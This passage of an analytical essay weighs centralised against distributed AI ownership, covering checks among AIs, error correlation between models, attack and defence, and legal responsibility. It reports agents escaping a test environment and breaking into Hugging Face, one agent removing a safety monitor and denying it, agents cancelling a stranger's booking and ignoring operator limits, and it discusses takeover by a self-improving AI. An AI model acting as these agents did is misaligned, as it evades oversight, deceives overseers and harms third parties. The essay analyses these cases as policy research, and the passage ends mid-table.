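
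The gym case is evidence against relying on a central provider's safety training. Andrew's agent used Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison. A careful laboratory had trained and was hosting that model, but it still cancelled a stranger's booking. The gym's software never checked whose booking it was cancelling, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Such a check could have prevented the cancellation, and other people's systems will need checks like it no matter who runs the agents.

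A hosted service with a proper login could distinguish the owner from a stranger, which would have stopped some of the manipulation in Shapira's experiment. A login would protect less against false instructions hidden in an email that the owner has asked the agent to read.

Centralisation caused one of the failures in that experiment. When an agent using Kimi K2.5 through Moonshot's hosted service was asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answer broke off with an "unknown error". The same happened when it was asked about research on censorship in Chinese models. Shapira and colleagues attribute these errors to the provider. An owner running the same weights at home would have avoided any filter on Moonshot's servers, but not any bias in the weights.

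### Agents run by laboratories

Large laboratories have also lost control of agents. In July, an OpenAI agent being tested on computer attacks escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI's AI Agent Incident Is Larger Than Previously Reported* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the agent kept pursuing its assigned objective and also reached a second company's system. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's agents had escaped control more than 80 times (*California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, IBTimes UK, 2026) and that it had missed warnings before the July attack (*California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, YAC News, 2026).

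These are allegations, and we would need the number of tests to turn the count of 80 into a rate. The laboratory had also set its agent to work on hacking, whereas Andrew had not. The comparison is still evidence against any simple claim that agents are safe when experts run them and dangerous when private individuals do. A laboratory's agents are often more capable than a private person's, so a single escape can do more damage.

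The clearest advantage of the centralised cases is that someone can be held responsible. California knew whom to sue, whereas Shambaugh had to ask an anonymous stranger to switch the agent off.

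## Whether many AIs with different owners check one another

If Scott Shambaugh had owned a capable agent, it might have spotted the attack on him within minutes and tracked down whoever was running the attacker. Zuckerberg expects widespread AI to protect people in roughly this way. His essay for Meta describes a healthy balance of power in which as many people and businesses as possible have superintelligent agents "aligned to their goals". These agents would check one another and compete as people do in an economy. Several leading laboratories, with models that have different values, would add a further check.

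The claim is that when many owners have AIs with similar abilities but different aims, and one AI starts to do serious harm, the others will stop it or keep the harm small. This requires that the AIs don't all share the same faults, that none is much stronger than the rest combined, and that defence keeps pace with attack. Defence keeps pace for Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyers because a court makes them take turns, but nothing makes his superhuman hackers take turns.

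### Three kinds of harm

Suppose that each of n owners has a small chance q, in a given year, of running a dangerous system, whether through malice, bad training or bad luck. If the owners are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the chance of at least one dangerous system in a year is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 per cent. The average would be ten a year. To lower the chance of any to 1 per cent, each owner's chance would have to fall to about one in a million.

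Any one system might help somebody start a pandemic, so that risk depends on the chance that at least one system is dangerous, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 owners. Harms that add up, such as misleading sales advice, depend on the average share of faulty assistants. That share is 0.1 per cent whether there is one owner or 10,000, though it varies much less from year to year with many owners. A third kind of harm happens only if most systems fail together, as when every bank's AI turns down the same person for a loan, or when AIs that should resist a coup all go along with it. The chance that more than half of 10,000 independent systems are dangerous at once is less than one in 10^11,000.

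That last figure depends mostly on the assumption that the AIs fail independently. Suppose instead that all the owners fine-tuned the same base model, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of having a defect that makes every copy dangerous.

| Arrangement | At least one dangerous (%) | Average share dangerous (%) | Most dangerous at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 independent owners | 99.995 | 0.1 | practically 0 |
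| 10,000 owners, shared base model | 99.995 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The 0.1 per cent in the bottom right corner would not change with ten million owners. Spreading the owners evenly over three unrelated base models, each with the same chance of a defect, would cut it to about three in a million, because two of the three would have to be defective. For this kind of harm, the number of unrelated base models matters far more than the number of owners.

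*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with more elaborate models, also using invented numbers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents trading in financial markets, where part of their combined behaviour does not average out however many agents there are. Closed models have this weakness too. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80 per cent of the market, and a flaw introduced by one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. Owners of open-weight models do not obviously rely on a wider range of base models, because many of their models descend from Qwen.

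The table leaves out the checking that Zuckerberg relies on. If other people's AIs stop 99 per cent of dangerous systems before they do any damage, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 succeeds falls from near certainty to 9.5 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over ten years. Stopping 99.9 per cent would reduce the yearly chance to 1 per cent. Checks can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but they have to be almost perfect when a single system can cause the harm.

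### Well-meaning owners who act alone

A careful, well-meaning owner can still do something dangerous. Suppose ten laboratories each consider publishing a model that would help vaccine researchers but also people who want to make a pathogen, and that publishing would do more harm than good. Each laboratory estimates the net benefit honestly, with a normally distributed error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true net benefit is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes is 82 per cent.

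When any member of a group can act for everybody, the most optimistic member decides, and the larger the group, the more mistaken that member is likely to be. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If one owner releases a model's weights, other owners' AIs can't do much about it afterwards, because nobody can recall the weights.

Requiring a majority of the ten to agree would cut the chance of a wrong decision to about 0.2 per cent. Giving every laboratory a veto would prevent almost all such mistakes, but if publishing would do good (a net benefit of +1), all ten would recognise this only 18 per cent of the time. A single gatekeeper with the same judgement would be wrong 16 per cent of the time, whether publishing was harmful or beneficial. The curse is therefore a better argument for making irreversible decisions jointly than for leaving them to one company. It is a much weaker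 argument where mistakes are small or easy to undo. People who act alone also sometimes do good that a group would have blocked, as when Perplexity removed the censorship from DeepSeek's model, which DeepSeek would probably not have approved.

### How independent the checkers are

Two AIs that check each other are useful only if one notices what the other misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept

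p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will miss the same claim 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7 per cent, and if the correlation is 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first misses.

Measured correlations between models' errors are well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Two of Meta's models, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97 per cent of their joint errors.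 More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Some of this agreement is expected, because such questions usually include a tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if firms had picked at random. Many of those rejected were presumably weak candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have turned down, so shared error doesn't explain the whole difference. But an applicant whom some firms' models misjudge can't rely on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

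Similar models also judge each other leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama was more accurate (51 against 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the questions). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, but the experiment can't show that the similarity caused the leniency. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, so AI checkers may become less independent as people rely on them more. Differences between models helped in training, where a strong model trained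 on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two made different mistakes.

Larger panels help less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. If k judges have an average error correlation φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391 this comes to 2.18, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they had erred independently. "Wrong" here meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, however, and about half of the unanimous errors consisted of seeing a contradiction where most people did not. The models may partly share a stricter idea of what a contradiction is.

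Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that the pairwise correlations predicted. That was only 17 of 330 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, a shared defect would produce this pattern, and averages over pairs would do little to reveal it.

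An owner might try to avoid the problem by choosing a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, training simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs. Family mattered so little because, under the formula, the joint error depends on how accurate each checker is as well as on how alike they are. Choosing a more accurate checker usually helped more than choosing an unrelated one.

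Some models seem to err independently on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from what was asked on 62 tasks. Eight models had very similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation is automatic, because two forecasters who both give a 20 per cent chance to something that then happens have made the same error, however differently they reasoned. Two models that check each other well on one kind of task may therefore do so poorly on another.

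The best-known evidence that AIs think alike is also the least relevant to safety, because AIs that give similar answers to open-ended requests might still be good at catching each other's frauds. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different models' responses were 71 to 82 per cent similar on a standard measure. Asked for a metaphor about time, most of them compared it to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this measure. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent passed the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but neither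 team collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues could also make the responses more varied just by changing the prompt.

That caution applies partly to all these experiments. They tested knowledge, judgement and style, not whether one owner's AI would notice that another's was planning an attack. A rival's AI, unlike a neutral judge, has a motive to look for faults, but that doesn't help if it can't recognise them. The experiments also mostly used models as their developers had released them. Further training by different owners might make the models' errors more varied, or it might leave a flaw from the base model in all of them, as backdoors and subliminal learning suggest it could.

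Using different models doesn't require different owners, either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one organisation can combine several algorithms into an ensemble that performs at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. A hospital, for example, could have three unrelated models review each prescription. With separate owners, though, no single person can switch off all the checks, which hardly matters for prescriptions but would matter a great deal in a coup.

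### Attack and defence

The strongest recent case for giving defenders their own AI is the break-in at Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent carried out in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to The Stack, the company first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

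The case shows that a central company's caution can leave a defender worse off than the attacker. GLM 5.2, an open model, helped with the investigation after the agent had already reached internal data and credentials, so the case doesn't show that open models keep attackers out. OpenAI has since provided a centralised remedy by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations fuller use of its models for defence. But Hugging Face got that access only after the attack, and a small company might not get it at all.

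Open models have helped attackers as well. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article published by the investment firm a16z, describe how one person used a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents started on 31 August, wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into their first victim in less than four hours. The campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries, even though many other people had capable AI at the time. The agents ignored a list of 28 countries that their operator had told them to avoid, so they weren't fully aligned even with the attacker.

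Faster patching helps much more against slow attackers than against fast ones. Suppose that after a flaw becomes public, half of the organisations that still need the fix install it each week. An attacker who needs four days to prepare will find 67 per cent of them still exposed, and one who needs four hours will find 98 per cent. If AI helps defenders so that half of those remaining install the fix each day instead, the share still exposed falls to 6 per cent for the four-day attacker and 89 per cent for the four-hour attacker.

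For this reason Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec tells organisations to stop relying on patches and assume that attackers will exploit their software (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). Galina Antova, who runs the defence start-up Kai, is more hopeful. She believes that attackers are ahead now but that better models could give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months (Alspach, 2026, *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*). She sells defences, and her forecast depends on organisations investing in them. Zuckerberg expects the matter to be settled once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. That is a reasonable hope, because even a very clever attacker can't break into a program with no exploitable flaws, but many schools will be running old software for years.

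Biology has no such end point, because nobody can verify that a human body is safe from every possible pathogen, and making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than copying a file. Zuckerberg's plan for the period before defenders win is also fairly centralised. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that its engineers can repair critical systems before anyone else has the finished ones. This would be useful, but it would give the government the strongest AI first, and the same essay lists government tyranny among the risks.

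### When one AI is much stronger

Checks also fail if one AI outweighs the rest, as Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI might. He adds in the Meta essay that a laboratory will fall behind unless it lets its AI use a substantial amount of computing power to improve itself. Let s be such an AI's share of the world's computing power and e its advantage in efficiency. It outweighs everyone else combined when es is greater than 1 − s, which means when

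s > 1/(1 + e).

The threshold is just under 1 per cent for e = 100, the figure in Zuckerberg's example, and about 9 per cent for e = 10.

Building enough computing capacity to reserve most of it for people's own goals, as Zuckerberg proposes, would not be enough by itself. If laboratories gave 20 per cent of the world's computing power to self-improving AIs that were 100 times as efficient, and 80 per cent to people's agents running on the old methods, the self-improving AIs would have 96 per cent of the intelligence. If the laboratories shared every improvement immediately, people's agents would have 80 per cent of the intelligence. The plan therefore depends on how quickly the leading laboratory shares what its AI discovers, and that laboratory would have the most to gain by waiting. Zuckerberg also says that a self-improving AI pursues its own goals by definition, and doubts that anyone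 can count on it to be benevolent.

Even this arithmetic may overstate the combined capability of many agents, because it equates a hundred agents with one that is a hundred times as capable. Ten thousand beginners, for example, can't beat a chess grandmaster by voting on the moves.

*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) suggests a way to keep the balance while AI improves. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Everyone first gets an assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers then improve AI by a step small enough that the new version couldn't defeat all the old ones combined, give the new version to everybody, and repeat. A developer who kept the latest version to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. Dickens gives this plan a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working and would prefer to pause the development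 of advanced AI. Keeping the steps small would take a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down a data centre whose owner cheated. The plan could therefore keep power spread among many owners only if a central authority was strong enough to stop any of them from racing ahead.

### Competition among obedient AIs

People could lose control even if every AI obeyed its owner and none was much stronger than the others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human work and thought. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and because the buyer has earned money too. In the United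 States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AIs did most of the work, much less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A government that got its taxes from AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens content.

Competition pushes owners to hand important decisions to AI even if they would rather not. Suppose that half of an industry keeps people in charge of these decisions and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other half leaves them to AI and grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, the firms run by people have a fifth of the market. The owners may all regret this result, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues add that the growing firms can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to reverse. They conclude that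 aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

A few large AI companies would face the same pressure, so this isn't an argument for centralisation. But it does undermine the idea that competition among owners' AIs protects people, because here competition causes the harm. A single authority could slow the process down, while thousands of owners would need rules that bound them all. Spreading ownership could solve part of the problem, since people who own productive AIs would have an income without a job. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy this way, but expect them to have less and less influence over what the economy is for.

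*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a large assumption, because people who are losing their livelihoods can still vote, strike and riot for quite some time, and any of these might interrupt the progress. Whether they would do so early enough depends on how fast and how visible the change is, and the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't settle either question.

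Rivalry could also turn into open conflict. Dickens fears that superintelligent agents with different goals might go to war, take revenge or threaten one another with torture, and carry out some threats to make others credible. Dickens also points out that a balance of power protects only those who already have some power, which excludes factory-farmed chickens because they will never have superintelligent assistants to represent them.

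### Whether open models can be contained

Two writers who accept many of these dangers still think the world can live with widely available models. Naam relies on the resilience of plural societies. That resilience is a fair reason to expect recovery from ordinary accidents and crimes, but Naam describes no mechanism that would keep a dangerous open model in check.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects defence to have the advantage even after the six months' warning that aligned closed models could give. Most owners can run an open model but can't improve it much. In 2016 Alexander opposed OpenAI's plan to be open, because it seemed then that anyone with the code could become a leading laboratory. That is much less likely now because training requires so much computing power.

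Alexander argues mainly that governments are bad at preparing for disasters but react strongly to the first one, as they did after the attacks of September 2001. AI will make a terrorist's anthrax twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly, and most biological attacks by people outside governments have killed nobody. Alexander thinks the first AI-assisted attack to kill two people would panic the government into banning everything. Campaigning for a ban before then would use up political support and fail anyway.

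Alexander acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that such attacks are so rare that none may happen in the interval between mildly and extremely dangerous AI. If there is one serious attempt every two years on average and the interval lasts six months, the chance of getting no warning is 78 per cent. If AI makes attempts more common, as Alexander expects, and there are four a year, the chance falls to 14 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how often attacks happen and how fast AI progresses, and nobody knows either.

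A late ban would also leave every earlier model in circulation, so it would work only if the last model published before the ban couldn't cause a catastrophe. And Alexander doesn't extend the argument to an AI that wants to take over, which would try to give no warning until it was ready. This kind of containment also depends mainly on a government that would ban open weights after the first disaster, rather than on AIs checking one another. Such a ban would end the arrangement that Naam hopes will keep people safe.

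## Dividing control between developers, owners and communities

Several arrangements let one party set some of an AI's values and another party set the rest. They give governments options between banning open weights and leaving every owner alone, and they give the public options between one company's values and a private copy of a model. The arrangements differ in who may change what and who can step in after a failure.

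### Ranked instructions within fixed limits

OpenAI divides control by ranking instructions. As OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains, each policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher one prevails in a conflict. The ranking is part of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). (The Spec's "developers" are businesses that build on OpenAI's models, such as an appliance shop with a sales assistant, not the laboratories that train them.)

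According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the ranking of rules in the Spec hardly changed in October. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and neither businesses nor users can override them. A user-level principle applies until the user explicitly overrides it. A guideline is a weak default that the model may drop if the context suggests the user would want something else. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and businesses can change. For example, GPT should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side, and it shouldn't take a side merely because the person would probably like to hear it.

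Suppose the appliance shop rents GPT and tells it to recommend only new machines. The customer with the clogged filter can't cancel that instruction, because the shop's instructions outrank the customer's. Only a root-level rule, which the shop can't override, could protect the customer. Such a rule could also keep a helpline number in a family's assistant even if the father wanted it removed, whereas a father who held the weights could train the model to leave it out. Fixed limits set by a distant company can therefore make an AI serve its user better when the user needs protection from the owner.

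The October revision moved one rule the other way, changing the duty to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now waive it. Side effects often fall on other people, like the stranger whose gym booking Andrew's agent cancelled, and the user is the wrong person to waive their protection. The change may matter little in practice, since OpenAI still expects GPT to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and Mowshowitz passes on an AI's opinion that users could already waive the duty.

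OpenAI also wants the model to use more judgement. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) said the model should obey users and businesses except in specific categories of harmful instruction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models should judge well where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which optimises for immediate approval fails its users, but that one which privately decides what somebody "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". GPT would presumably show Daniel the sums for his café and then help with whatever he decided.

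After a failure, OpenAI can change the instructions or weights for everyone, and it expects GPT to cooperate with correction and shutdown. But a written ranking doesn't guarantee obedience. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and a week before the revision it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, Constantin reports.

OpenAI can also change everyone's defaults for reasons unrelated to failure. In October it cut back its instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, which Mowshowitz regards as a mistake. The company invites the public to disagree but makes the decision itself. It has written that it wants "AI that more people can access, understand, and help shape". So far the public can read the rules and comment on them, which is more than Grok's users could do when xAI changed its prompt at night, but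 the public has no vote.

### Custom training on a provider's servers

A customer can train its values into a model's weights without having a full copy of the model. The customer chooses the training examples, while the provider chooses the original model and runs the training on its own machines. The provider can reject examples, add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the training objective, test the trained model and refuse to serve it. If the model later misbehaves, either party can switch it off.

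Screening the examples is the weaker of the provider's two checks. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that examples that would pass any content filter can still undo a model's refusals. The other check, testing the finished model, should catch much of that damage.

The tests can't show whether a change to a model was accidental or deliberate. If a locksmiths' school deliberately trains its model to discuss locks, the model will look damaged, so someone at the provider has to hear the school's explanation and decide whether to accept it. The customer also gives up privacy. A hospital that wants to train on conversations with patients has to send those conversations to the provider, and if the provider screens them, at least its software will process what was said.

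Correcting a flaw in the original model is also slow. The provider can replace the model within hours, but each customer's low-rank matrices were trained as an addition to the old weights and may do something different, or nothing useful, when added to new ones. The provider would have to repeat every customer's training on the repaired model and test every result again. Customers who want to leave face a similar problem. They can take their examples to a competitor, but their trained matrices are useful only if the competitor hosts the same original model. Other companies can host it if its weights are open, so open weights give some protection even to customers who never download anything.

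### Values chosen by a community

Neither arrangement gives much say to anyone other than the provider and paying customers. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, wants communities to decide what "aligned" means. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang argues that a small circle of researchers and executives now picks the data and objectives for systems that billions of people use, and has no special insight into what those people value. In a chart in the article, GPT's answers to questions about values match local people's answers less closely the more a country's culture differs from that of the United States.

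Tang's main evidence is a trial in Taiwan, where AI-generated advertisements were defrauding people in 2024. One showed a fake Jensen Huang giving investment advice. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what should be done. They then brought together 447 people, matched to the population by age, education, region and occupation, to deliberate in groups of ten. By Tang's account, parliament unanimously supported new laws within months, and the scam advertisements were gone by 2025.

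The trial is good evidence that a few hundred ordinary people can agree on a rule for a technology quickly enough to be useful. It is only indirect evidence about alignment, because the participants decided what to do about advertisements and nobody trained a model on their conclusions. There was about one participant for every 450 messages, so people with the time and desire to deliberate were probably over-represented, even if their ages and occupations were typical. The laws and their enforcement also helped make the advertisements disappear. Experts might have proposed similar laws, though perhaps with less support.

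Tang proposes getting a community's values into a model through reinforcement learning from community feedback, which rewards replies that people with opposing views all find reasonable. Suppose 60 per cent of a town rate one reply 9 out of 10 and the other 40 per cent rate it 1, while everybody rates a second reply 5. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, so training on the average would favour it. If the reward is instead the lower of the two groups' ratings, the second reply wins by 5 to 1. This protects the minority and is a sensible way to describe a local planning dispute. But it doesn't help Ana, Ben and Chloe, who wanted different career advice, because a model trained this way would give all three the list of pros and cons.

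Peter and Devlin argue that the method should depend on the context of use, which partly answers this objection. A school's AI tutor and a court's translation software affect different people, and neither group needs to decide what career advice Ana gets. Peter and Devlin concede that such strategies can't replace broader changes in society.

Somebody still has to decide who belongs to the community, and an organised faction could try to fill it with supporters. Tang suggests representative citizen bodies, proof that each participant is a real person, and public logs. Some prototypes also cite the published rule behind each answer, which would help outsiders spot a breach. A town that holds the model's weights can then correct the model itself if it has the skills, but one that rents its assistant must ask the company to change it. A member who disagrees with the community may be no better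 off than under a company. This could happen to the 15-year-old who needed the helpline number if her town agreed with her father.

In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published a map of existing alternatives to concentrated AI, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. They drew on 36 interviews, nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, and case studies by OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI. They found working alternatives at every level except chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models. The map shows that people can build such systems, but it is weaker evidence of how well the systems serve their users, because the builders wrote the case studies about their own work.

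The two exceptions matter a good deal for alignment. A community that can't train a large model from scratch has to start with someone else's, and inherits any slant or hidden behaviour in it. Vance-Law and Bligen add that the alternatives needn't match the most advanced models, and that most of them fall outside the safety debate about those models. That is reassuring for a town's planning assistant, but it also means that such projects can't do much about the harms a single very capable system might cause.

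### Who answers for a modified model

When several parties have shaped a model, the law has to decide which of them is its provider. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, including notifying regulators of the most advanced ones. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle what happens when somebody else fine-tunes the model. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

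That threshold is very high. When an owner trains all of a model's weights, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a third of the computing power means about a third of the tokens. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. If the shop trains three times on 500 examples of 400 tokens each, it uses 600,000 tokens, about an eight-millionth of the threshold. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to change what R1 would discuss. For that many examples to reach 5 trillion tokens in one pass, each would have to be 125 million tokens long.

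The threshold spares small owners from duties meant for large laboratories, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as catching modifiers only in exceptional circumstances. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that few modifiers meet it now, though more may later, and that those who do have duties only for their modification. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since training on a hundred harmless examples can be enough to undo most of a model's refusals. A threshold based on behaviour would be more relevant but harder to write. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's research centre, describe how hard it is to decide how much a model's behaviour must change before it counts as a new model, and recommend experiments to test how well measures such as computing power predict that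 change.

The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold, but Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible. That provider may not know about the modification, and can't undo it if the weights are open.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law and will enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It intends to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI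 Act*.

Under a second European rule, Article 25 of the Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system to a high-risk purpose, becomes the provider of the resulting system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a firm that rents a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. The firm becomes a provider because of the tool's purpose, even though it has not changed the model's weights. It is much less clear whether it would also be one if it gave all its employees the chatbot and someone in the personnel department used it to compare candidates.

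CERRE gives a harder example from a hospital. One vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. If the first vendor improves its scoring through a planned update, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system, and perhaps nobody has made a substantial modification in the legal sense. The rules for high-risk systems won't apply until late 2027 or 2028, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidance on them.

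The appliance shop probably falls outside both rules. It uses far too little computing power for the first, and selling washing machines is unlikely to count as high-risk under the second. Consumer law still forbids the shop from deceiving customers, but neither rule would require it to test the assistant before a customer asks about money or health.

### Responsibility and control

The dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes a simpler principle. Whoever controlled a choice that could have prevented a harm should answer for that choice. Model developers would answer for testing and release. Websites that distribute models would answer for checking files and showing where they came from, and product builders would answer for permissions, logs and requests for approval. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. The essay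 compares this to road safety, where manufacturers must meet standards, drivers need licences, and bars can lose their licences.

The principle works well in several of the earlier cases. For example, the gym's booking software let a stranger's agent cancel a reservation, so its makers would share responsibility with Andrew and with the company that trained the model. The principle also explains what is wrong with some stricter proposals. Nobel and colleagues discuss one, California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed duties after release that amount to a ban on releasing model weights, because developers can't fulfil those duties when they can't patch or monitor other people's copies.

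But an owner can control a system without knowing its risks. The shop controls its fine-tuning but has no idea that 500 friendly transcripts might weaken the model's refusals. Making the shop liable would give it a reason to find out, or to go back to a hosted service. Assigning responsibility also does little if nobody can find the responsible person, as Scott Shambaugh discovered. And a developer could use the principle to shed responsibility by publishing the weights and giving up control of what happens next. The essay deals with this by treating publication as a choice the developer controls. It would let governments block a release given clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. It reports having seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model had reached that point.

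### Four tests

The table compares the arrangements on how well the AI fits its user's values, how likely someone is to damage the model by accident, how easily someone can correct a fault in every copy, and how exposed the arrangement is to capture. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Arrangement | Fit with the user's values | Accidental damage | Correcting a fault everywhere | Exposure to capture |
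|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, one set of values | Poor where people disagree | Rare, but reaches everyone | Fast | High |
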